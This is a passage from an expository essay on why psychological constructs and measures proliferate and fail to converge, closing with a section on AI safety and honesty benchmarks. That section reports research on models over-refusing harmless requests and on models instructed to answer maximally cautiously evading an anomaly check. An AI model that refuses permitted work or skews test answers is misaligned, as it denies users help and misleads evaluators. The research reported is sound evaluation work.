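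They first had to decide how similar two scales must be to count as the same. They assumed that personality has at least five distinct constructs and at most 100. If scales were spread evenly over five constructs, about four pairs in five would measure different things, so they treated the least similar 80 percent of pairs as different. With 100 constructs, only about 1 percent of pairs would measure the same thing, so they treated the most similar 1 percent as the same. They applied the same percentages to the scales' names.

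The search produced 340 candidate jingle fallacies and 164 candidate jangle fallacies. The two orderliness scales were among the jingle cases. But only 5.9 percent of the jingle cases involved the same construct in different inventories. Most involved near-synonyms such as "friendliness" and "amiability". Most of the jangle cases arose partly because the scales shared items. For instance, a conscientiousness scale and an organization scale had seven items in common. Neuroticism and emotional stability appeared especially often, but psychologists usually regard these as opposite ends of one trait, so some of the cases may be differences in naming rather than mistakes.

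Wulff and Mata also regrouped the scales under 68 names instead of 277, which left 228 candidates, fewer than half as many as before. Almost all of the remaining cases were jingle fallacies, because broader names cover more varied scales. The method can't establish that 68 is the right number. The 1 percent rule, which assumes a maximum of 100 constructs, counts about 1,050 of the roughly 105,000 pairs of scales as the same. With a maximum of 20, it would count about 5,250. Wulff and Mata acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and say that experts would have to agree on the likely number of constructs, which is much of what personality researchers have been arguing about.

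The answer also depends on which items researchers analyse together. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, ALIGNS, on about 349,000 questionnaire items and used it to examine 31 anxiety items and 35 depression items from a carefully developed American set of health questionnaires. The model's representations correlated on average at 0.75 for pairs of anxiety items, 0.78 for pairs of depression items, and 0.68 for mixed pairs. When the researchers analysed the 66 items alone, they found two factors that mostly matched the intended division. When they added 17,180 other items from behavioural medicine, most of the 66 fell on a single dimension, which a separate language model named "emotional distress".

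Both results can be correct, because anxiety and depression can look distinct when compared only with each other and similar when compared with a wide range of disorders. But doctors choosing a treatment may need the narrower comparison, since some drugs for anxiety don't help people with depression and may harm them.

These correlations are based on the wording of the items, not on anyone's answers. Wording is useful for predicting answers, but only roughly. When Wulff and Mata used their model to predict how strongly personality scales correlate, ignoring whether the correlation is positive or negative, the predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the observed values for items the model had not been trained on. That leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained.

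Similar sentences can also differ in important ways. ALIGNS gave "I felt upset" and "I felt upset for no reason" a correlation of 0.87, yet someone whose mother has just died might agree with the first and reject the second. Wulff and Mata give the example of stress, which can mean a feeling that people report or a hormone level in their blood. The two are close in meaning, but a theory may need to distinguish them.

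Survey answers are not a completely independent check, because people also respond to wording. *What are we really measuring?* argues that items may load on different factors because of differences in vocabulary rather than in psychological processes. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) objects more broadly that the meanings built into questionnaires and language models obscure the difference between modelling data and measuring something. Hartman's position seems the most reasonable: similar wording suggests that two constructs may be the same, and researchers then need other evidence to find out. An editor could use such a model to find the twenty existing scales closest to a proposed new one, which most reviewers could not do from memory.

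### Why old measures are rarely retired

Psychologists have good career reasons to introduce constructs. Bowling and colleagues note that an article that introduces a new construct may attract hundreds or thousands of citations, as the 2007 article on grit did, and that citations help researchers win promotion and help journals gain prestige. Someone who shows that a construct is redundant gets less credit and may offend colleagues who have built their work on it. The journal that first published the construct is also unlikely to publish a challenge to it.

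A psychologist can also write a ten-item questionnaire in an afternoon, whereas searching the literature for a suitable scale may take much longer. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* notes that fully validating a measure takes years and rarely happens outside a handful of common questionnaires, most of them clinical or about personality. So a researcher who needs a measure for one study can save a lot of time by writing a new one and skipping the validation.

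Even a careful comparison may not eliminate a construct, because the inventor of the second scale can say that half of what it measures is new. Correcting for unreliability would bring the correlation between the scales up to 1, but Bowling and colleagues say that few studies account for every major source of error. When people fill in both questionnaires at one sitting, their habits of answering can also raise the correlation and make different attributes look alike. A defender of a new construct can therefore cite a low correlation as evidence that the construct is distinct and attribute a high one to the method.

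Other sciences have had clearer ways to remove their duplicates. Bowling and colleagues mention the dinosaur *Dracorex hogwartsia*, which later analyses identified as a young *Pachycephalosaurus*. Wulff and Mata point out that chemists have discarded more proposed elements than the 118 in today's periodic table. Chemists could do this because claims about an element lead to definite predictions about laboratory results. Few psychological constructs lead to such definite predictions, and when a prediction fails, researchers can often revise the construct's definition and keep its name.

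Psychology also has no body with the authority to retire a measure. A committee can remove a diagnosis from the American psychiatric manual, but nobody can withdraw a questionnaire that anyone may copy from an old article. Guidelines on obsolete tests don't oblige researchers to stop using them.

### Rules for new measures

Elson and colleagues want journals to take on some of this authority. Under their guidelines, researchers who introduce a new measure would have to show in a separate sample that it isn't redundant, and editors would reject measures without validity evidence from independent data. Researchers who alter an existing scale would have to justify the change, decide on the scoring beforehand and publish every item. Elson and colleagues also propose an open repository of each measure's standard version, scoring rules and typical scores for the population, so that researchers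 can find and reuse existing measures.

Bowling and colleagues go further and call for a temporary moratorium on new constructs in organizational psychology. It would last until journals adopted a checklist requiring authors to compare a new construct with a wide range of existing ones, collect data on at least two occasions, correct fully for measurement error and repeat the results in several datasets. Journals would also publish replications and invite researchers who disagree about whether a construct is redundant to design a study together. Bowling and colleagues advise employers to be sceptical in the meantime. A company that already surveys job satisfaction, for example, may gain little by paying for a new survey of "employee engagement".

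The checklist would probably prevent many duplicates, because it requires comparisons that authors now have little reason to make. A moratorium would be harder to enforce, since a researcher could present a new construct as part of an old one. Hartman mainly criticizes the emphasis on redundancy for addressing the jangle fallacy while neglecting the jingle fallacy. If journals push researchers to merge constructs, the field may end up with fewer names that each cover more unlike things. "Organizational justice" already covers both whether people think their pay is fair and whether they think their boss explains decisions honestly.

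### In defence of variety

Some psychologists think the growth in measures is mostly good for the field. In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often have to adapt a measure to another language, culture or age group to keep it valid. Different theories may also need different measures, and psychopathy has many questionnaires partly because it has many theories. A finding that appears with only one questionnaire may not be about the construct at all, so researchers need other measures to check it.

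Those who defend having many measures find their best example in general mental ability, which has perhaps more tests than any other construct. Because rival designers built different test batteries, psychologists could compare them and learn that they yield nearly the same general factor, which research with a single standard test could not have shown.

The example supports variety only when someone compares the results. Researchers gave several intelligence batteries to the same people, but a scale that is used only once provides little evidence about agreement. Iliescu and colleagues also say that researchers tend to abandon poor measures when better ones are available, and that most new measures soon disappear while a few become widely used. The long use of the Hamilton depression scale is evidence against the first claim. The second may be true, but Anvari and colleagues found that the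 few successes have not made the field less fragmented. The Big Five are a better example for defenders of proliferation. Bowling and colleagues, who criticize proliferation, credit personality researchers with absorbing "prudence", "dependability", "will to achieve" and several other constructs into conscientiousness. But researchers introduced grit after that consolidation, and Wulff and Mata use grit and conscientiousness as their standard example of a jangle fallacy.

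Both sides support an open repository. Iliescu and colleagues add that it would need a common technical format for describing tests and their data, and that an international group of experts could develop this format.

*Questioning Psychological Constructs* (2023) questions the assumption that each construct should have one precise meaning. It proposes treating constructs as areas rather than points. An area has several parts, overlaps with its neighbours and may vary with circumstances, so no single measure can cover all of it. On this view, the gap between a construct and its measures exists because people are complicated, and better definitions won't close it. Replacing broad constructs with narrow, precisely defined ones might make individual results more certain but harder to connect with one another.

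If attitudes or autism are areas, a modest correlation of 0.5 between two tests with the same name may mean that each test covers a different part. Averaging them could then give a better picture than either alone. The proposal describes many everyday concepts well, and it explains why researchers keep finding something that the existing scales leave out.

A broad construct still needs a boundary, because without one any measure could count as a measure of it. A questionnaire that combines fear of strangers with a liking for solitude could be a good measure of shyness, broadly defined, or it could be a mixture of two unrelated traits. Accepting that constructs are broad doesn't help psychologists decide which it is. They still need a reason to group the two traits, such as a shared cause or a treatment that changes both.

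## Why temperature converged and psychological attributes have not

Thermometers also multiplied before they converged, and physicists were still correcting the air thermometer nearly two centuries after Halley complained about the lack of a common standard. Binet published his first intelligence scale in 1905, so psychologists may just need more time. Critics have proposed other explanations, and if some of them are right, more time will not help. The debate continues in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl, 2025), which introduces fifteen articles that trace psychology's problems to its basic theories and methods, not just to careless research.

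### Attributes that may not be quantities

The gap between 10 and 20 degrees is the same size as the gap between 50 and 60, but the gaps between ranks can vary. The winner of a marathon may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who finishes an hour ahead of the next runner. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that anyone who claims to measure an attribute has to show that it is a quantity and build a procedure for estimating how much of it there is. He thinks his colleagues have built the procedures but adopted a definition of measurement that lets them skip the question of whether the attributes are quantities.

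Unless researchers establish that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in depression, the result of a drug trial can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose two patients on one drug finish with depression scores of 10 and 10, and two patients on another finish with 4 and 15. The averages are 10 and 9.5, so the second drug looks slightly better. But if the scale only ranks patients, a researcher could equally label the highest score 20. The ranks would stay the same, but the second drug's average would rise to 12, and the first drug would look better.

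Binet had doubts of this kind about his own scale, writing that it didn't measure intelligence the way people measure surfaces, but produced "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Terman underlined the phrase in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside it. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, argues that Binet was right. In a heterogeneous order, the levels form a ranking, but the steps between them differ in kind. Michell uses Kant's example of the series human, primate, mammal, vertebrate, animal. Each concept is more specific than the next, but nobody can say whether the step from primate to human is larger than the step from mammal to primate.

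Michell's most detailed example is a scale of functional independence in old age, which Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, sets out in full. It lists twelve abilities, which old people typically lose in roughly this order:

1. climbing stairs
2. getting into a bathtub
3. bathing
4. walking
5. dressing the upper body
6. using the toilet alone
7. getting into bed
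8. dressing the lower body
9. moving about without a wheelchair
10. bladder control
11. personal grooming
12. bowel control

A person who can do everything another person can, and one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe. Michell sees no common quantity of independence that both losses reduce, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask which loss is larger. He extends the argument to mental abilities, since a student has to learn different things to move from easy to moderate maths problems than to move from moderate to hard ones.

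Michell argues that temperature does not have the same defect. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, but he treats these as differences between states of water, not between temperatures, because other substances melt and boil at different temperatures.

If Michell is right, tests will still rank people well enough for most practical decisions, but psychologists won't find simple laws like those of physics. Different causes will operate at different levels of ability, so a lesson that helps weak maths students may do nothing for strong ones. Michell would replace the score with a description of what each student knows and can do.

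Larroulet Philippi, a philosopher of science, replies that Michell's definition wouldn't give even a ranking. Suppose Ruth can climb stairs but can't bathe alone, Paul can bathe alone but can't climb stairs, and they are otherwise alike. If independence is just the set of a person's abilities, neither is more independent, because each lacks an ability the other has, and they aren't equally independent either. The same problem arises whenever each of two students gets a maths question right that the other gets wrong. This is a good objection to Michell's definition, but it does little to help anyone who hopes for a proper scale, because measuring people on a scale requires at least being able to rank them.

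His more important reply is that psychologists can suppose the attribute is not just a list of abilities but something that underlies them and helps to cause them. This cause could come in amounts even though its effects differ in kind. It doesn't have to be a substance, since gravitational force is a quantity without being one. Michell in effect adopts a formative reading, and his opponents a reflective one. Michell's argument therefore can't settle whether g or extraversion is a quantity until psychologists know whether there is a common cause.

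Even if Michell is right about quantity, that wouldn't explain why psychologists disagree about what their constructs mean. Geologists agree on what the Mohs scale ranks, even though it only orders minerals by which ones scratch which. Diamond scores 10 and corundum 9, but diamond is several times as hard by other tests.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Günter Trendler, another critic, argued in *Measurement Theory, Psychology, and the Revolution That Cannot Happen* (2009) that psychologists can't manipulate and control psychological attributes well enough to discover whether they are quantities. Someone studying heat could put a flask over a flame and keep the rest of the apparatus the same, but nobody knows how to raise a person's conscientiousness by a set amount without changing anything else.

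Trendler's main target is conjoint measurement, a method from 1964 that was supposed to show that an attribute is a quantity without adding units together, as one adds lengths by laying rods end to end. Suppose a teacher can only rank exam results, and finds that these three groups do equally well:

| Motivation | Hours of study |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 2 |
| High | 1 |

Each step up in motivation makes up for one hour of study. If this trade-off also holds among students who study longer, the two steps are equal, and the teacher has begun to measure motivation.

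To use the method, the teacher must find students with exactly the same motivation and keep everything else constant. The example also relies on hours, which people already know how to measure. In a 2019 article discussed in Gelman's blog post *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019), Trendler argues that the method always relies on another quantity in this way, and so has no advantage over ordinary indirect measurement.

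One reader of the post objected that if measurement required identical conditions, physicists couldn't measure anything either. The reader added that perception researchers have experiments designed to affect one mental process at a time, but allowed that this may be harder for stable traits such as personality. *The cat came back* (2012) argues that Trendler seems to confuse what must be true for measurement with what people must know. The distinction matters for the history of heat because mercury thermometers tracked temperature long before anyone could show how evenly mercury expands.

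The evidence on intelligence gives Trendler some support. Retesting, extra schooling and brain training all changed scores, but none clearly changed g without changing anything else. If Trendler is right, psychologists won't make further progress by refining their statistics unless they also find better ways to intervene.

### Theories too weak to correct a test

Thomson's theory let him and Joule calculate how far an air thermometer was off, but psychiatrists have no theory of depression that would let them calculate how many points the Beck inventory is off for a severely ill patient.

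The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in 1978 that theories in his field come and go without producing much cumulative knowledge. Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argue in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* that this is still true, mainly because good psychological theories are extremely hard to develop, in part because psychologists have relatively few robust phenomena to explain. *Invisible Hands and Fine Calipers* (2021) also finds little improvement since Meehl, and recommends building theories in mathematical form. If weak theory is the obstacle, psychologists can make progress again, but not by collecting more data with the same tests.

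The history of heat supports only part of this explanation. Regnault used no theory of heat to show that air thermometers gave matching readings, and scientists had largely settled on the instrument before Thomson defined what it measured. Weak theory therefore can't be the whole reason depression scales differ in which patients they rate as most ill. It is a better explanation for intelligence testing, where the batteries already rank people similarly but psychologists lack a theory of what the ranking measures.

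Intelligence research also shows that mathematical theories may not be enough. It has a very robust phenomenon, the positive manifold, and precise theories of how it arises, but several of those theories imply the same correlations. Psychologists need theories that make different predictions and experiments that test them, but Trendler doubts whether they can manipulate the attributes. Mayrhofer, Büchner and Hevesi (2024) are more pessimistic. In *The quantitative paradigm and the nature of the human mind*, they attribute psychology's failed replications mainly to a poor fit between quantitative methods and the nature of the mind, which better mathematics would not fix.

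### Fechner's way into the circle

To check that a test measures an attribute, a psychologist has to know how scores depend on it, but learning that seems to require already being able to measure the attribute. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* uses the history of thermometry to argue that "empirical means alone cannot determine this relationship," so investigators have to assume something first.

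*Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (Luchetti, 2024) examines how Gustav Fechner, a German scientist, dealt with this problem in the mid-nineteenth century. Fechner wanted to measure the strength of sensations, such as how heavy an object feels. He could weigh the object, but he had no instrument to measure the sensation.

He began with a finding by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber. The smallest increase that a person can notice is a fixed fraction of the starting amount. Suppose the fraction for weights is 2 percent. Someone holding 100 grams will notice 2 more, but someone holding 1,000 grams will need 20 more. Fechner made this just noticeable difference his unit of sensation. Going from 100 to 200 grams then takes about 35 units, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 35. Doubling the weight always adds the same amount of sensation, which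 gives a logarithmic law:

E = z log R

E is the strength of the sensation, R is the strength of the stimulus as a multiple of the weakest one a person can detect, and z is a constant.

The law depends on several assumptions that Fechner couldn't test. He assumed that sensation is a quantity, that every noticeable difference feels equally large, and that people can add these differences together like grams. Luchetti points out that Fechner also assumed all people share the same physiology, which allowed him to validate his scale with himself as the only subject. He repeated the comparisons many times to allow for errors of judgement, but this couldn't show whether other people's senses worked the same way.

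In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another or one weight half as heavy. Compared with these judgements, the noticeable differences weren't all equal. Stevens replaced the logarithm with a power law:

E = kRᵃ

Here k and a are constants that depend on the sense. Under this law, doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by a fixed factor, 2ᵃ, whereas under Fechner's law it adds a fixed amount. Researchers still debate whether the two laws are compatible, but Luchetti counts Fechner's scale as a successful first step because later researchers could use it to make exact predictions and discover where it failed.

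Investigators overcame the circularity in thermometry in much the same way, by using an imperfect standard to collect the evidence that corrected it. On this explanation, researchers can safely start with an unproven assumption as long as they later find out whether it was wrong. Fechner regarded his choices as provisional. Psychologists who add up questionnaire answers make similar assumptions, often without stating them, and rarely test them later.

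Luchetti warns against expecting the rest of psychology to repeat this success. Fechner could relate a sensation to a weight that anyone could put on a scale, but a questionnaire about anxiety has no such external standard, and people may interpret the same question differently. *Statistics is not measurement* similarly compares test scores such as IQs to the price of a bag of apples rather than its weight. A shopkeeper can trace the weight back to the standard kilogram, but the price depends on the market, just as a test score gets its meaning from how other people scored.

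### Two readings of a scowl

Researchers have argued for a century about whether anger, fear and sadness are distinct natural kinds. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, think evidence hasn't settled the argument partly because the two sides belong to incompatible research traditions. In the typological tradition, "anger" names a biological and psychological state that is much the same in everyone. In the relational tradition, it is an everyday word for a collection of episodes that differ between people and situations and that someone has to interpret as anger.

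Barrett and Theriault describe a review of about 100 studies, with 22,000 participants from 20 countries. Participants shown photographs of posed scowls chose "anger" more often than chance would predict. A typological researcher may conclude that people everywhere recognise a scowl as the expression of anger, while a relational researcher may conclude only that people match scowls to anger in this kind of experiment. "More often than chance" is also a low standard. If participants choose among six words, guessing would produce "anger" about 17 percent of the time, so 40 percent would be well above chance even though most people had chosen something else.

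If a new study using other methods found that angry people often don't scowl, a typological researcher might suspect that the study was flawed, whereas a relational researcher would expect expressions to vary and would try to find out what they depend on. Barrett and Theriault conclude that the two sides are "speaking past each other". But Barrett is a leading defender of the relational view, and typological researchers might not accept this description of how they treat contrary evidence.

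If the dispute persists because researchers belong to rival traditions, more studies of the same kind won't change either side's view. But investigators of heat also belonged to rival traditions, and they could all use the same thermometers while they argued about what heat was. Emotion researchers have a harder problem because they disagree about which episodes count as anger. To test whether angry people scowl, they need to identify those people without looking at their faces. They could ask the participants, or insult them and assume they are angry, but a critic can reject either method.

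### People who respond to their labels

Classifying water by its temperature doesn't change its boiling point, but people may act differently when they know how others have classified them. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his best-known examples was multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. In his 2006 essay *Making Up People*, he wrote that patients had two or three personalities at first, and an average of 17 within a decade. Psychiatrists then came to expect the larger numbers and revised their description of the disorder.

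If looping is common, psychologists may describe a group correctly and still find a few decades later that the description no longer fits. They would have to keep revising their measures as the group changed, and might never converge. Looping probably varies between attributes. Luchetti notes that people's awareness of being studied is likely to affect simple sensory reactions less than tasks that depend on language. Looping is plausible for psychiatric diagnoses and personality, where people learn the labels and apply them to themselves. It does much less to explain the dispute over g, since the positive correlations between mental tests have persisted for more than a century.

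Some psychological concepts also contain value judgements, as the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova has argued about well-being. A man who feels content but has given up everything he once hoped to do would score high on a questionnaire about satisfaction and low on one about purpose and achievement. Researchers can't tell which measures well-being better by correlating the two, because the answer depends partly on what makes a life go well. Alexandrova doesn't conclude that the research is merely subjective, but she wants researchers to state their value judgements and open them to criticism, including from the people they study.

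On her account, researchers could come to agree about well-being, but partly by arguing about values. Agreement about other concepts may also depend on value judgements of a kind that nobody had to make about temperature. Lippmann complained that intelligence testers had to guess which abilities life requires, and psychiatrists have to decide how much suffering or disability makes a low mood an illness.

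### The case for patience

In *Heating up the Measurement Debate* (2016), Bringmann and Eronen drew on the history of temperature to argue that psychologists could still succeed. A 2011 article by the philosopher David Sherry had encouraged them and several others. As Larroulet Philippi recounts, investigators provisionally treated temperature as a quantity and grew more confident as their predictions succeeded, though no single test proved that it was one. Sherry was more cautious about psychology. He left psychologists to compare their achievements with those of Joseph Black, the eighteenth-century chemist who distinguished heat from temperature, and to be encouraged or discouraged by the result.

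Optimists can also point out that temperature once faced objections like Michell's. Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat was a quantity because two hot bodies don't combine to make a hotter one, the way two rods laid end to end make a longer one. Temperature is a quantity even though they were right about the bodies.

In *Causal Rasch models*, Stenner, Fisher and colleagues (2013) write that "in no case was an attribute born quantitative" and add that history contains no confirmed quantity that later turned out to be only a ranking. That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because attributes that nobody managed to quantify never became confirmed quantities. Michell accepts that temperature began as a matter of degree, but answers that "it does not follow that all concepts admitting degrees are quantitative".

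Larroulet Philippi thinks optimism is defensible only if psychologists say exactly how amounts of the attribute would affect what they observe, check whether this holds, and revise the theory or the test when it doesn't. His main example is Charles Richter's 1935 scale of earthquake magnitude. Earlier scales combined effects such as public alarm, fallen plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression scale combines symptoms. Richter instead supposed that a single quantity, magnitude, explained the largest swing that a particular kind of seismometer recorded, once he had corrected for distance and limited himself to Southern California.

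This made the idea testable. Suppose one earthquake moves the needle of a nearby instrument by 20 millimetres and another moves it by 2. At a more distant station the readings might be 5 and 0.5. The stronger earthquake should produce ten times the movement at both stations, and different stations should assign each earthquake the same magnitude. When Richter and others later extended the scale to other regions, they found problems with it and developed better scales. This progress also counts against Trendler, because seismologists made it without being able to control earthquakes.

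The nearest psychological example is the Lexile system for measuring reading. It relies on a model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the reader's ability, b, and the difficulty of the question, d:

P(correct) = eᵇ⁻ᵈ / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵈ)

Suppose one student has an ability of 1 and another an ability of 0. On a question of difficulty 0, the first has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly and the second has a 50 percent chance. On a question of difficulty 1, their chances fall to 50 and 27 percent. The first student's odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times the second's on both questions, just as the ratio between two earthquakes' readings is the same at every station.

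Most test designers estimate difficulty from how many people get a question wrong. The Lexile researchers predict it from sentence length and word rarity, so their theory can be proved wrong. Stenner and colleagues propose a strict test. If a text becomes 100 units harder and the reader improves by 100 units, the reader should understand as much as before, whether they are a beginner or an expert. The researchers call it an unproven conjecture that passing this test would show that reading ability is a quantity. They also rightly accept that a good statistical fit isn't enough without an experiment, since, as Michell points out, a series of different skills could fit the same model. Stenner works for MetaMetrics, the company that makes the Lexile system, so independent researchers should run the test too.

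Larroulet Philippi considers the Lexile system the right kind of attempt, but doesn't claim that it has succeeded. He thinks such attempts are rare, and cites critics who say that most test designers avoid theory and apply standard statistical models whatever the subject. Researchers who rely on classical test theory also can't use his defence, because a true score in that theory doesn't represent an underlying cause.

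If the Lexile system passed its strictest test, psychologists would have good evidence that they had found a quantity. Teachers could still doubt that this quantity was all they meant by reading ability, because a short sentence of common words can be hard to understand if it is ironic.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations:

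| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The attributes aren't quantities | Trade-offs between ability and difficulty change along the scale, even in careful experiments | The same trade-off holds for beginners and experts |
| Nobody can isolate them | Interventions keep changing several attributes at once | A treatment changes one attribute by a predictable amount and leaves the others alone |
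| Theories are too weak | Fields with more exact theories start to correct their tests | Exact theories multiply, but tests and disagreements stay the same |
| Validation is circular | Researchers make more progress when they have an external standard, such as a weight or a text | An external standard makes no difference |
| Traditions read data differently | Rivals design a study together and still interpret the results in opposite ways | Rivals agree beforehand what would change their minds, and one side does change |
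| People respond to labels | Symptoms change after a diagnosis becomes famous, mostly among people who have heard of it | Symptoms change equally among people who haven't heard of it |
| Psychologists need more time | Predictions become more accurate with each revision | Decades of theory-led revision bring no improvement |

Michell and Trendler are both pessimists, but a reading experiment could distinguish their positions. If Trendler is right, researchers won't be able to change reading ability cleanly enough to run it. If Michell is right, they may be able to run it, but 100 units will mean something different for a beginner than for an expert. Stenner and colleagues recommend following the same readers over time, because a pattern that holds across a population may not hold for any individual in it.

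We can tell whether a dispute is about values by looking at what people disagree over. If researchers agree on every fact about a contented man but still disagree about whether he is doing well, a more accurate questionnaire won't resolve their disagreement.

The argument that psychology needs more time is the hardest to test, because its defenders can always ask for more. But seismologists used Richter's scale to make predictions they could check within a few years, and psychologists who treat an attribute as a quantity could be expected to make checkable predictions too. For many psychological measures, nobody has said what result would show that they are wrong, so by that standard they haven't begun the process that took two centuries for temperature.

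## Measures of safety and honesty in AI models

Researchers who test AI models have some advantages over psychologists. They can ask the same model thousands of questions in an afternoon, repeat a question with one word changed, and compare hundreds of models. Developers consult scores on these measures, called benchmarks, when they decide whether to release a model, so it matters whether a test of safety or honesty measures what its name suggests.

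In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how designers of language-model benchmarks handle this question. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. A language model then screened out papers that didn't fit, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Pairs of reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately, so small differences between the review's percentages mean little.

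About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often measured contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". About 53 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, 35 percent compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are no worse than those for many psychological scales, though few people designing those scales were deciding whether to release a product to millions of people.

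### Eight safety benchmarks, three factors

Some researchers have begun to analyse benchmarks with item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. The Rasch model behind the Lexile system is its simplest form. A common extension adds a number, a, for how sharply a question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones:

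P(pass) = eᵃ⁽ᵇ⁻ᵈ⁾ / (1 + eᵃ⁽ᵇ⁻ᵈ⁾)

Suppose two questions both have a difficulty (d) of 0, and two models have abilities (b) of 1 and −1. The first question has an a of 0.5, so the models pass it 62 and 38 percent of the time. The second has an a of 2, so they pass it 88 and 12 percent of the time, which makes it a much better test of which model is stronger. "Ability" here means whatever the benchmark gives credit for, which may just be a tendency to refuse requests.

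Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47 percent of the variation between models, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. They kept three:

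| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | What those benchmarks are for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | The first three test refusal of harmful requests; OR-Bench-Hard tests willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Truthful answers; refusal of harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Refusal of harmful requests; harm that depends on context |

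HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated strongly with each other (0.89), but both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard scores (−0.67 to −0.77). A model can do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including a programmer's question about how to kill a process, but it will then do badly on OR-Bench-Hard.

Averaging the two kinds of test hides this trade-off. Suppose one model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 40 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 70 percent and answers 65 percent. Both average 67.5 percent, but few developers would consider them equally suitable for the same product. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out, any combined score involves choosing how much each outcome matters.

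The benchmarks' names are also a poor guide to which ones agree. Five of the eight are supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, but two of these, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench, load mainly on other factors. This looks like the jingle fallacy, the assumption that measures with the same label measure the same thing. A developer who replaced HarmBench with AdvBench because both are supposed to test refusal could end up with a different ranking of models.

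Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors by looking at the benchmarks' content and the pattern of loadings, much as psychologists named extraversion and Thurstone's primary mental abilities. They write in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that they "eyeballed carefully", and they warn in the paper that the names are "not necessarily validated constructs". The name "truthfulness" doesn't explain why a test of refusal belongs to that factor. The "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect the scoring method shared by AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching strings of text. Campbell and Fiske raised a similar possibility about multiple-choice tests.

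The number of factors is also unsettled. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between them. The evidence against a single safety factor is much stronger.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, raise a broader doubt about the standard methods. Psychologists developed them for human data, and data from AI benchmarks are often different. Human tests typically have thousands of test-takers, whereas there are relatively few models and many are closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem when they split their models into two halves. The 25 AdvBench questions that best separated the models in one half kept only 28 percent of their power to separate models in the other. The team raised that figure to 68 percent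 by restraining extreme estimates.

The method can already save money. About ten questions, chosen to suit each model, reproduced the full HarmBench ranking almost exactly. However, a short test that reproduces a long one has the same problems of meaning, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that the match doesn't show that either test predicts safety in ordinary use. A consistent pattern of answers also doesn't show how a model usually behaves. When the researchers told models to be as cautious as possible on every question of a test, a check for odd patterns of answers flagged only 35 percent of the runs. They caught most of the rest by comparing the scores with the same models' earlier ones.

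### Same name, different rankings

A single benchmark can measure several things. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the HarmBench results of 81 AI models. Some items are direct requests for harmful help, some put the request in a longer context, and some ask for copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate factor for each type predicted held-out answers better than any one-factor model. The factors for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song or a novel depends mostly on what a model has memorised, so a low score on those items may reflect a good memory rather than a willingness to do harm.

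Stewart and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score did equally well on each item, which is a form of measurement invariance. Thirteen items failed this check, but only one failed when they matched models separately on each type of request. The developers' models had differed partly because the overall score combined different kinds of items, although the researchers say real differences between the developers could also have contributed. Ai2, an American research institute, found a similar mixture in the WildJailbreak benchmark, where the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning.

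The broadest comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), follows Campbell and Fiske directly. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and excluded eight with unreliable rankings. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, benchmarks in the same group often had correlations near or below zero. Tests of reasoning and knowledge had the opposite problem, because the two groups correlated with each other about as strongly as tests within each group did.

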